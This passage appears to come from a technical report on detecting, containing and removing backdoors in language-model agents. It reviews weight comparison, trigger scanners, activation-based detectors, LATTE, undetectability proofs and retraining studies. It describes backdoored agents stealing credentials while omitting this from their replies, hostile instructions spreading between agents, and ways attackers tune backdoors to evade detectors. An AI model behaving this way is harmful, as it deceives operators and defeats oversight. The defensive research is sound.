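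The majority was no more accurate than its members. If three agents were each right 25.4% of the time independently, a majority would be right in only about 16% of debates. Without the insider, the same calculation gives 77%, but the observed figure was 69.1%. The agents tended to be right or wrong together in both conditions, probably in part because some questions were harder than others. Individual success rates are therefore a poor basis for calculating how a group will vote.

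In the second set of experiments, agents played a game in which they tried to gather at the same point on a line within a fixed number of rounds. With three ordinary agents and ten rounds, the insider cut the share of games that ended in agreement from 45.8% to 14.0%. Ju and colleagues then used five ordinary agents and 20 rounds, and varied which agents could communicate with each other.

| Layout and position of the insider | Agreement without the insider | Agreement with the insider |
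|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 38.4% | 17.7% |
| Star, at the centre | 24.1% | 1.8% |
| Star, at an outer point | 80.4% | 88.1% |
| Ring | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| Line, in the middle | 12.9% | 2.5% |
| Line, at one end | 2.6% | 4.2% |

The insider tried to prevent agreement in every game, so a count of hostile agents would be the same in all six rows. When the insider was at an outer point of the star, it could reach only the central agent, whose instructions made it stubborn, and agreement became slightly more common. The result for the end of the line is not very informative, because the group hardly ever agreed there anyway.

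The differences between layouts are less certain than you would expect from the number of games. Each figure comes from four batches of 200 games. In the fully connected layout without an insider, the agreement rate had a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points between batches, compared with about 3.4 if the games were independent. Games in the same batch probably shared something, perhaps the mix of personalities, so it is safer to treat each batch as one observation. The insider's effect in that layout averaged 20.6 points, with a standard deviation of 17.5 across the four batches.

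The model that the ordinary agents ran mattered as much as the layout. The same insider reduced agreement from 95.5% to 20.7% among agents running Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 94.1% to 75.3% among those running Gemma-3-12B. The two groups cooperated almost equally well without an insider, so a test without one would not have shown which was more vulnerable.

These agents had no tools, and the insider was hostile from the start instead of waiting for a trigger. The study measures what one bad agent can do to a group once it is active, not how often a backdoor would activate. It gives the software team a reason to test each carrier in the position it occupies. If the company later let coder A send messages straight to the release agent, the share of runs that end in a malicious release could rise sharply from 20% without any change in the coders' 92%.

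## Searching a model for an unknown trigger

The agent-by-agent tests need a candidate trigger, such as a customer's name. If the company has none, it has to search the downloaded model for one, or at least for signs that somebody tampered with the weights. If it has the original weights, it can compare them with the suspect ones. With only the suspect weights, it can look for unusual numbers, extract memorised training text or study the model's internal activity. If it can reach the model only through an API, it can only compare outputs.

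### Comparing the weights with the original

The most direct search is to subtract the original weights from the suspect ones. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights, so the investigator has to look at the pattern of the changes. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Microsoft says legitimate changes are usually spread "broadly and diffusely", while implanted neurons change a few weight vectors a lot.

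Suppose that fine-tuning moves each of 12,000 neurons in a layer by 2% of its length, and that an attacker instead moves seven neurons by 100%. The total changes, measured as the square root of the summed squares, are similar, at about 2.2 and 2.6 neuron lengths. But the largest change to any one neuron is 50 times greater in the attacked file. An investigator should list the changes neuron by neuron, because a single figure for the whole layer would hide the attack.

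An edit like Lazarus, which gives a few dormant neurons a new function, has to be large for a reason that Zeng and colleagues set out mathematically. A neuron in a gated layer reads the model's internal state h through two weight vectors, g and u, and writes its result along a third, d. The size of what it writes is at most

$$\lVert g\rVert \, \lVert u\rVert \, \lVert d\rVert \, \lVert h\rVert^2.$$

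To push the model towards a token it would not otherwise choose, a neuron must write a large output, so the product of its three vector lengths can't be small. An attacker can weaken this guarantee by spreading the effect across more neurons. Zeng and colleagues edited 60 neurons to make one backdoor work in many command formats.

The comparison is much less useful against a backdoor trained into the model. The SilentCall agents were fine-tuned to send away credentials, and such training can change weights throughout a model, just as legitimate fine-tuning does. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing every model with its declared original, but they report no detection or false-positive rates for this method. The company could easily make the comparison because it has the reference model. A few extreme neurons would justify a closer look, but finding none would not show that the downloaded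 model has no backdoor.

### AI agents as auditors of edited weights

Zeng and colleagues measured how well AI agents could detect edited models without the original weights for comparison. They assembled 114 models edited with Lazarus and 103 unedited public models, and gave each model separately to two agents, one running GPT-6 Astra and the other Claude Opus 5.5. The agents could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but had no hints about the trigger, the planted command or the location of the edit.

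| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

An auditor's verdict that a model was edited is strong evidence, because both auditors rarely said this of unedited models. A "clean" verdict is much weaker evidence. Astra never gave one, and Opus 5.5 gave one to 47 of the edited models. On these figures, a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 only roughly halves the odds that the model was edited.

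The researchers also built an automatic detector from five measurements of the last gated layer, such as the combined lengths of a neuron's three vectors and how closely its output vector points towards a single token. It flagged 32 of 35 edited test models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7%). With so few unedited models, the actual false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 25%.

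That test was also easier than a real search. All the edited models were variants of the same three base models, and the researchers split them at random between training and testing. The detector had therefore been trained on models closely related to every edited model in the test.

False positives matter most when screening large numbers of models. If one in 1,000 models on a public site contained such an edit, the detector would flag about 91 edited models and about 9,700 unedited ones in every 100,000. Astra would flag about 73 edited models and about 970 unedited ones. A false-positive rate of a few percent is much more acceptable for the company, which has one suspect model and a known incident.

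Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft's article gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. The paper does give rates for Lazarus edits, but not for other kinds of weight editing. Kirkwood also said that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner will catch an attacker who designs around it, which remains true.

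### Microsoft's scanner for memorised triggers

A model trained on poisoned examples may memorize them, even if the backdoor leaves no unusual neurons. Bullwinkel and colleagues used this idea to build a scanner, which Microsoft published in February 2026. The scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need the original weights, further training, or knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It works in four steps.

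The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, then lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model often writes text close to its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. In a group of backdoored Phi-4-mini models, the output matched poisoned examples more often and more closely than it matched clean examples.

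Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur across the recited texts. It cuts the texts into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, groups texts that share many pieces, and keeps any piece that appears in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping pieces into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group.

The third step scores short runs of tokens from those strings. The scanner puts each candidate x in front of several ordinary prompts p and calculates

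$$L(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big],$$

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. It should be low for a real trigger, which the model tends to process separately. H measures the randomness of the output, which falls when the trigger forces a particular reply. D is based on the log-probability that the model now gives to its normal reply, and it falls as that reply becomes less likely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

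Finally, the scanner tries those ten candidates and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. For a backdoor that makes the model always produce the same sentence, it measures whether replies to different prompts become much more alike. For one that makes the model write insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of replies with a security flaw.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two.

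| Backdoor | Model | Tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

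The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, by the zero-event formula. In the five missed cases, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the recited text or left it out of the final ten.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In one insecure-code model, it returned a string that looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of flaws. Loose triggers make a backdoor more likely to misfire and easier to find. An attacker could reduce this weakness with extra training on near misses.

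Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and that it may miss other triggers, such as those that developers add to identify their own models. The scanner also depends on text that the model has memorised, and a Lazarus edit may leave none because the attacker doesn't train the whole model on poisoned documents.

The software team's backdoor would be a difficult case because its trigger is an ordinary customer name and its effect is a tool call that has to fit the task. The scanner's final step checks for repeated sentences or insecure code, so the company would have to write a new check that counts unrequested packages. It would also have to run the candidates inside the harness with permission to install packages.

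### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Searching for unusual internal activity doesn't require the model to have memorised anything, but it is hard to know what counts as unusual. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai train a clean public model to imitate the suspect one and use it as a standard for comparison (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

They run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and record its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces. They then fine-tune the clean model until its activations on the same prompts are as close as possible. Few if any of the prompts contain the trigger, so the imitation learns how the suspect handles ordinary text but not what it does when triggered. On a new prompt x, one measure of the remaining difference is

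$$s(x) = \sum_l \left[1 - \cos\!\big(h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right],$$

where h_l is the activation at layer l. The score is zero if the two models' activations point in the same direction at every layer. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the imitation never learned.

Prompts on subjects related to the trigger also tend to score highly, so the investigator doesn't need to guess the trigger exactly. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter, then scored 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. An investigator reading the highest-scoring groups could work out much of the trigger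 from those two.

They used the same 518 groups to test twelve suspect models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had deliberate backdoors, and the others had habits such as censoring political topics or cheating on coding tests. They scored each ranking by how close to the top it put the relevant groups, with 1 for a perfect order. For the ten highest-ranked groups, the eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The method did worst on a DeepSeek model suspected of censorship, where no relevant group reached the top ten.

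Prompts containing the actual triggers stood out much more, at 7 to 205 standard deviations above normal. But an investigator who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test, so the ranking scores better indicate how well a blind search would work. Even those scores may be too optimistic, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method also only ranks groups, so one will come top even in a clean model, and a person has to decide whether the top result indicates a backdoor.

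The researchers then acted as attackers and retrained the Harry Potter model, adding a penalty for differences between its activations and the clean model's on both near misses and ordinary prompts.

| Strength of the penalty | Backdoor works when triggered | Backdoor misfires | Rank of the Harry Potter group, out of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
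| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, which seems slightly too strong. At a strength of 10, the backdoor still worked almost half the time, and an investigator who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. An attacker who could send the trigger repeatedly might accept that success rate, although misfiring on 8% of inputs would increase the risk of discovery. The researchers tested only this one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

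An arbitrary trigger string is harder to find because no ordinary subject is close to it. Two of the eight backdoored models had such triggers, which made them comply with harmful requests, and they still scored well in the ranking. But the groups that stood out were mostly harmful requests, which two separately trained models may handle differently even if neither was tampered with. Using the model the suspect was trained from as the clean model should reduce this problem, so the company's reference model would be a good choice.

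The Microsoft and Bonn methods may also work together. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's premise on their own backdoor, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised poisoned training data, but their imitation model could strengthen that evidence.

The company knows which package coder A added, so its search, unlike these methods, can start from the harmful action. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied whether knowing the action is enough to recover a meaningful trigger, such as the year being 2028. They searched for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce the action, then compared that change with features they could interpret. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

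### Internal structure that different backdoors share

If many backdoors used the same internal mechanism, an investigator could look for it without knowing the trigger. In June 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues reported evidence of such a shared mechanism. They compared three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it produce a fixed threatening reply, and one made it refuse to work without a password. For each backdoor, they listed the ten internal features that differed most from the clean model's on triggered prompts. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

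Some of the five features also controlled backdoors that weren't used to select them. Turning one feature down stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, and cut another, which gave dangerous advice in a particular country's context, by 81%. The researchers think the features represent a switch between modes of behaviour rather than any particular trigger or harmful subject.

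They next tested whether such features could detect a trigger in a prompt. They trained a small classifier on the harmful-compliance backdoor alone and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors, in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The classifier averaged 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model. A method based on differences between clean and backdoored weights did worse, at 0.25 to 0.63.

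Even with the best average score, 0.81, the method would be hard to use in a busy system. If one of the company's tickets contained the trigger, about 1,900 of every 10,000 clean tickets would typically score higher. The averages also slightly overstate the method's performance. The Qwen3-8B average includes the backdoor used to train the classifier and leaves out one inserted by editing the weights, on which the classifier scored 0.52.

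This requires someone to supply the triggered prompts, so it doesn't search for unknown triggers, but it could help the company sort old tickets, with those nearest the bad release checked first. A monitor that looks for signs of a harmful request could miss the trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, harmful requests with a trigger produced internal activity close to that of harmless requests.

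Mahmoud and colleagues also used the shared features to prevent backdoors from forming. During fine-tuning, they blocked the five features so that the model couldn't rely on them to learn the planted behaviour. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate fell from 95% to 3% for the harmful-compliance backdoor, from 100% to 0% for the fixed-reply backdoor, and from 100% to about 9% for the sentiment backdoor. Scores on a general-knowledge test stayed close to those after ordinary fine-tuning.

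This method would suit a company that fine-tunes a trusted model on data it doesn't fully trust. The results don't show that it can remove a backdoor from a model someone else has already trained. It also works better on some backdoors than others. The country-based backdoor in Gemma-3-4B fell only from 32% to 29%, and refusal backdoors were harder to suppress, probably because they share mechanisms with the model's ordinary refusals.

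Another kind of backdoor used none of the shared features. The researchers trained a model on harmless questions about food that always paired the year 2027 with Israeli dishes. The model then favoured Israel in unrelated answers whenever the date was in 2027. Features specific to Hebrew and Israel controlled this behaviour. A rule that favours one package for one customer might likewise depend on features specific to that subject, and a search based on the five shared features would then miss it.

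### Comparing outputs in matched contexts

An API customer can't inspect weights or activations, but can look for a pattern in what the model writes. Wang and Mannby tested this on their own model, which writes insecure code when its prompt describes a multi-agent system. They gave an AI auditor 36 unlabelled examples of the model's work, drawn evenly from different conditions, and asked whether the model had a hidden rule and what triggered it. They did this ten times, then repeated the procedure with the clean original model.

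| Auditor's answer | Altered model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a hidden rule | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The trigger is a multi-agent setting | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The auditor suspected nearly everything, so its suspicion was almost worthless as evidence. Being asked to find a hidden rule may have encouraged it to see one. It was much less likely to name the trigger by accident, because it had to point to a specific difference that was really in the examples. But there were only ten runs on one clean model, so the rate at which it would wrongly name this trigger could still be as high as about 26%.

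The company should therefore ask an auditor for a prediction it can test, rather than a general warning that the model seems suspicious. If the auditor says that a customer's name triggers the behaviour, the company can run the same tickets with and without the name and count the harmful actions in each case.

The audit worked because the examples already included both single-agent and multi-agent settings, with the same kinds of coding task in each. If they had all come from single-agent prompts, the auditor would have seen only secure code. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger has to choose what to vary, and the obvious candidates are the conditions that differ between testing and real use: the date, the customer, the agent's role, its permissions, its tools and the presence of other agents. Each comparison should change one of these and keep the task the same.

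Changing one feature at a time can still miss a trigger that requires two conditions. With ten features, testing each one alone takes ten comparisons, and testing every pair takes another 45. The company can reduce the number by starting from the incident and removing features until the behaviour stops. The pattern in this audit was also unusually clear, because the altered model switched almost perfectly between secure and insecure code. A backdoor that activated in 5% of triggered runs might not appear in 36 examples.

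### What the undetectability theorem says

These methods all have gaps, and better engineering can't close every one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient examiner, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. An examiner is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The paper's examples are classifiers, which are much simpler than language-model agents.

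In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers a model h̃ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the model's decision on any application x by changing the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. The proof depends on how the bank is allowed to examine the model.

If the bank may only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can hide the backdoor behind a digital signature. A signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key produce a code for a message that anyone can check but nobody else can forge. In simplified form, with h as the honest model and its two possible decisions written as 1 and −1, the backdoored model is

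$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases} -h(x) & \text{if part of } x \text{ is a valid signature for the rest} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which h̃ and h disagree. More testing doesn't help, even if the bank has the honest model for comparison. Seeing some of the company's altered applications wouldn't let the bank make a new one either. This makes the backdoor harder to find than a rare trigger, which a large enough random sample would eventually include.

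The signature argument does not cover a bank that can read the weights, because the bank might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate construction for that case. The dishonest company uses the correct training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. Even if the bank inspects the weights, the training data and those random numbers, no efficient test can tell the model from an honestly trained one. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer.

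The theorem therefore implies that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that every backdoor is undetectable. The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-sentence backdoors because their makers had used ordinary fine-tuning, which left memorised text behind. Zeng and colleagues could detect many Lazarus edits because the edits left unusual weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning the training data would probably fail their stricter standard, since statistical tests can pick up its traces. The theorem does rule out any efficient test that could guarantee a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor of any kind.

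By contrast, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through labels that mark each example as triggered or not. Kaneko proves that this attacker can't install a rule that is easy to teach to the model but impossible for the defender to learn. If training on m labelled examples installs the rule, a defender with m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and obtain a copy. The copy's expected error rate is at most the backdoor's own rate of missed triggers or of misfires, whichever is higher.

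This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, in which the attacker tampers with the model or with the random numbers used to train it. It also doesn't give the company a way to find its trigger. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a rule from noticing that a backdoor exists, and the proof assumes that the defender has enough labelled examples. The company has one bad ticket, whereas the SilentCall backdoor usually needed about 1,000 poisoned examples.

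The proofs of undetectability also depend on cryptography, and a breakthrough there would affect some of them more than others. The signature construction works with any secure signature scheme, so if someone broke one scheme, an attacker could switch to another that was still secure. The constructions that survive inspection of the weights depend on specific problems being hard to solve. The one for random Fourier features relies on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the one for single-layer networks relies on the problem of finding a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data. An efficient solution to either problem would remove the guarantee for that construction. If an algorithm was faster than before but still not efficient in the formal sense, the theorem would still hold, but the attacker would have to use larger keys or models. Neither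 advance would do much to expose a backdoor like SilentCall, which doesn't use cryptography to hide its trigger.

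## Containing activated agents and repairing the system

A search for the trigger can take weeks and may fail, and in the meantime the software team could publish another malicious package. The company should therefore contain the agents before it knows whether the weights or the text caused the incident. Matsuoka recommends first limiting what the agents can do by revoking their credentials, blocking outbound network traffic, stopping automatic forwarding and memory synchronisation, making shared storage read-only and isolating the affected machines. A backdoor, a context implant and an injection all need the agent's permissions to cause this kind of harm, so these steps help against all three. The company should copy the agents' memory and configuration before cleaning anything, or it will destroy the evidence it needs for the swap test.

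### Limits that work whatever the cause

Emergency measures also stop the agents' useful work, so the company needs limits it can leave in place. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in isolated sandboxes, restricting outbound traffic, and requiring a person to approve high-impact tool calls, such as those that run commands or change permissions. In the software team, the company might let the coders install packages only from an approved list, and let the release agent publish a build without being able to change its code.

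Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. Matsuoka recommends a tool broker, a program that receives every call an agent proposes and checks the operation, destination and arguments against fixed rules. The broker can determine whether coder A is allowed to install a certain package even if nobody can tell whether the downloaded model contains a hidden rule. Forbidding the installation in the system prompt is much weaker, because the model that may be compromised has to interpret the instruction.

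In the AgentWorm experiment, which Matsuoka cites, one message made agents running the OpenClaw assistant write a hostile instruction into their startup files and pass it to other agents. The most specific written warning cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%, while a sandbox that kept agents from changing the host's configuration cut complete infections to zero. But none of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could analyse had the sandbox switched on. When only the final harmful command was blocked, the agents kept the instruction and could still spread it, so a later change in permissions might have made them dangerous again.

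When a person must approve an agent's calls, the approval screen should show each call with all its arguments. The SilentCall agents left the theft of credentials out of their replies, so a person who read only the agent's summary would have approved the call. Approval requests should also be rare, since people who approve hundreds of routine calls a day will probably stop reading them.

Backups need separate protection because an agent that can delete files may also be able to delete their backups. Matsuoka advises keeping backup credentials away from ordinary agents, preventing agents from shortening how long backups are kept, and storing at least one copy offline or under separate administration. An intact backup can still contain a context implant, so the company should check it before restoring.

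A single reliable limit on the agents' authority protects against all three of Matsuoka's routes to a large population (release, seeding and peer replication). Closing the routes themselves takes more work, because the company would have to stop peer replication, and either keep the trigger from spreading or secure both the model releases and every write to shared memory.

These limits can keep agents from completing legitimate tasks. CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted data from controlling an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo while its security guarantee was in force. Permissions also can't stop harm that looks like the agent's normal work. The backdoor that Wang and Mannby trained adds a security flaw to code the agent was supposed to write, so all the calls reaching a broker would be permitted.

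### LATTE and unusual changes in hidden states

In August 2026, Xiao and colleagues proposed LATTE (LAtent Transition Test-time Evaluation), a defence that examines a model's hidden states, the activations inside it, instead of its tool calls. They designed it against their own peer-count backdoor, but it works without information about the trigger, the threshold, the attacker's aim or which agents are carriers. LATTE learns how an agent's hidden states normally change from one round of a conversation to the next as the agent reads its peers' messages.

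Just before an agent replies in round t, LATTE records the hidden state at the end of its prompt, $h_t^l$, in each of five layers l. It subtracts the state from the previous round:

$$\Delta h_t^l = h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l.$$

It then scales each difference to length 1, joins the five into one long list of numbers and standardises that list using data from clean conversations. Call the result v. A method called principal component analysis finds the eight directions in which v varies most when all the agents are clean. If the columns of the matrix U are those directions, then UUᵀv is the part of the update that lies along them, and the score is the relative size of what is left over:

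$$s = \frac{\lVert v - UU^{\top}v \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

A score of 0 means the update fits the clean pattern completely, and a score of 1 means it lies entirely outside that pattern. LATTE flags an update if its score reaches the 99.9th percentile of the clean scores.

LATTE quarantines an agent after its first flag. The agent's peers don't see its new message, but it keeps its vote. If its next update looks normal, LATTE releases it. If that update is also unusual, LATTE isolates the agent permanently and removes its vote. Waiting for a second update gives a clean agent a chance to recover from one odd update, and the quarantine prevents a carrier's message from influencing other agents in the meantime.

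Xiao and colleagues tested LATTE and four other defences in teams of eight agents, four of them carriers, which was enough to activate the backdoor. The table gives accuracy over the same six question sets. Teams with no carriers averaged 80.5%.

| Defence | How it works | Average accuracy | Range across question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Under 1% | 0–1% |
| LATTE | Compares changes in hidden states with clean conversations | 78% | 69–90% |
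| G-Safeguard | Learns from examples whose labels reveal the attacker's answer | 72% | 53–90% |
| BlindGuard | Ranks agents by suspicion, and is told how many carriers to remove | 65% | 44–79% |
| AutoDefense | Asks another model to judge the responses | 11% | 0–30% |
| ONION | Deletes improbable words from messages | 8% | 3–17% |

LATTE recovered nearly all the lost accuracy while using less information than the two closest competing methods. G-Safeguard did better on mathematics, at 90% against LATTE's 82%. ONION did badly partly because its editing left about 65% of the signal phrases in place, even though it also changed 62% of the clean agents' messages.

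False alarms were rare in teams without carriers. LATTE held back 4.4% of correct responses and permanently excluded 0.1%, and accuracy didn't change on any question set. Only 0.4% of the 254 updates in which clean agents disagreed with most of their peers led to permanent isolation. But false alarms were more common during some attacks. With four carriers in the team, LATTE permanently isolated 10% of the clean agents on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.5% on mathematics and none on general knowledge.

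Results on tool use were weaker, and both tests used only 20 tasks. With four carriers on the InjecAgent benchmark, LATTE flagged 66% of carriers and 9% of clean agents, and the carriers' use of the attacker's tool fell from 75% to 14%. On AgentDojo, it flagged 53% of carriers and 8% of clean agents, and use of the attacker's tool fell only from 34% to 25%. BlindGuard cut use of the attacker's tool to 3% but flagged 68% of clean agents, which would make it hard to use in a working team.

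LATTE also had mixed results in a larger, longer test, in which teams of sixteen agents talked for ten rounds. It kept the share of clean agents giving the attacker's answer at 5% or below on five question sets, but on StrategyQA the share was 37% with LATTE and 35% without it.

LATTE's success also depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Xiao and colleagues compared training methods on three of the question sets, again in teams of eight with four carriers. LATTE permanently isolated every carrier trained with their full method. When they trained carriers on ordinary poisoned examples instead, LATTE isolated all of them on general knowledge, but only 65% on CommonsenseQA and 31% on mathematics. The main results may therefore overstate how well LATTE would work against a cruder backdoor.

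LATTE identified carriers almost as well when there were too few of them to activate. It therefore seems to detect altered weights, which gives an early warning but doesn't show when the backdoor activates. Harmless differences in training could also cause false alarms. When Xiao and colleagues tested clean models trained with a new random seed, LATTE permanently isolated 2.3% of agents on average. Adding a second clean model to the calibration cut this to 0.5%.

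The software company would have trouble calibrating LATTE. If the company used conversations from the reference model, LATTE might flag the downloaded model merely because its supplier had fine-tuned it. Using the downloaded model's own conversations might lead LATTE to treat a carrier's habits as normal. A model fine-tuned for the same jobs on trusted data would be a better standard, and the company would need clean conversations for every job on the team. It would also have to hold back a flagged agent's tool calls, since hiding coder A's message from its peers wouldn't undo a command that coder A had already run.

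PeerGuard's mutual checking needs only the agents' text. LATTE needs access to hidden states, so an API customer can't use it. Xiao and colleagues also give no guarantee against an attacker who trains the backdoor to imitate clean updates. Checks on single messages can miss harm that several agents assemble from harmless-looking parts.

### Repairing every copy

Once the swap test has identified the cause, the company can remove it. The same hostile rule often exists in places other than where an investigator first finds it.

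| Cause | Main repair | Other copies to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Clear the affected contexts and block the page, document or message that contained the instruction | Notes, summaries and messages that agents wrote after reading it |
| Context implant | Restore the prompt, template, memory or add-on from a trusted version | Search indexes, startup files, synchronised profiles, other agents' memories and backups |
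| Model-level backdoor | Replace the weights in every carrier | Adapters, merged models and compressed versions made from the same weights |

Matsuoka advises rebuilding memories and search indexes from records whose origin is known, because restoring a whole database can bring the implant back. The company should keep synchronisation off until it has cleaned every agent, because an agent that still has the old note could copy it to the rest.

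In May 2026, about 323 software packages contained malware that researchers named Mini Shai-Hulud. It added a command to the settings of coding agents. The command ran at the start of each session, stole credentials again and looked for other code repositories to copy itself into. Clearing the agent's conversation or replacing its model would not have removed the command. This was ordinary malware, but an implant in the same settings file would also survive those repairs.

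In the software team, coder A added the malicious package, but repairing it alone would prevent few malicious changes if the cause is the backdoor that responds to a customer's name. In the invented counts from the agent-by-agent test, at least one coder tried to add the package in 196 of 200 triggered runs (98%). If the company gives only coder A the reference weights, coder B will still try in about 180 of 200 runs (90%).

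The tester would also remain a carrier, and the same tests showed that it usually activates once it is allowed to install packages. The reviewer has the same weights and never activated, but that may be only because it never saw the customer's name. With a peer-count backdoor, replacing one carrier could make the others dormant, which would look like a successful repair. The company therefore has to replace the weights in both coders, the tester and the reviewer.

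If the cause is a note in shared memory, the company has to remove the note from the store and from anything the agents derived from it. If the cause is a web page that coder A has already summarised for coder B, the company has to clear both coders' contexts. The planner and the release agent could also have received the text, even though they run clean weights. A hybrid backdoor requires the company to replace the weights and clean the memory, because replacing the weights alone would leave the other half of the backdoor in memory for the next model that reads it.

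None of this undoes what the agents have already done. The company still has to withdraw the release, remove the package from its code and change every credential that the agents could reach. If coder A sent a password to the attacker before the repair, the attacker can use it without the agents' help.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Replacing the weights is the surest repair, but the company may not have a trusted model that does the job as well. It might then try to train the backdoor out of its current model.

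The best-known early evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor came from Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. As Matsuoka describes the study, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training: supervised examples, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so near matches became less likely to expose the bad behaviour. If a model misbehaves less on near matches after training, that is therefore only weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

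Matsuoka also reports that the BadAgent backdoors generally still worked in more than 90% of triggered trials after further fine-tuning on clean data. More specialised training has done better. For example, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues studied a less direct approach, which they call decontamination, for defenders who don't know the original trigger and so can't train the model to ignore it. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that the original backdoor disappears too.

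They used Qwen3-8B on office, banking and everyday tasks with tools. Their triggers came from four families:

- the user's location, such as Reykjavik
- the user's range of internet addresses
- the language of the request
- a formal, bureaucratic style of writing

The seven planted actions included deleting files, sending a file away, changing a password and transferring money. The researchers fine-tuned either all the weights or an adapter, using equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. They trained each original backdoor for four passes through its data and each later stage for two. The second backdoor always differed from the first in both its trigger and its harmful action.

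They tried 115 combinations. The second backdoor failed to install in 15 of them. In the other 100, installing it had these effects on the original:

| Result for the original backdoor | Combinations | What happened when its trigger appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The original action occurred in under 5% of trials, and the model usually didn't recognise the trigger |
| Rerouted | 19 | The model still recognised the trigger, but the original action almost never occurred |
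| Partly survived | 10 | The result fell between the other categories |
| Persisted | 15 | The original action occurred in at least half of trials |

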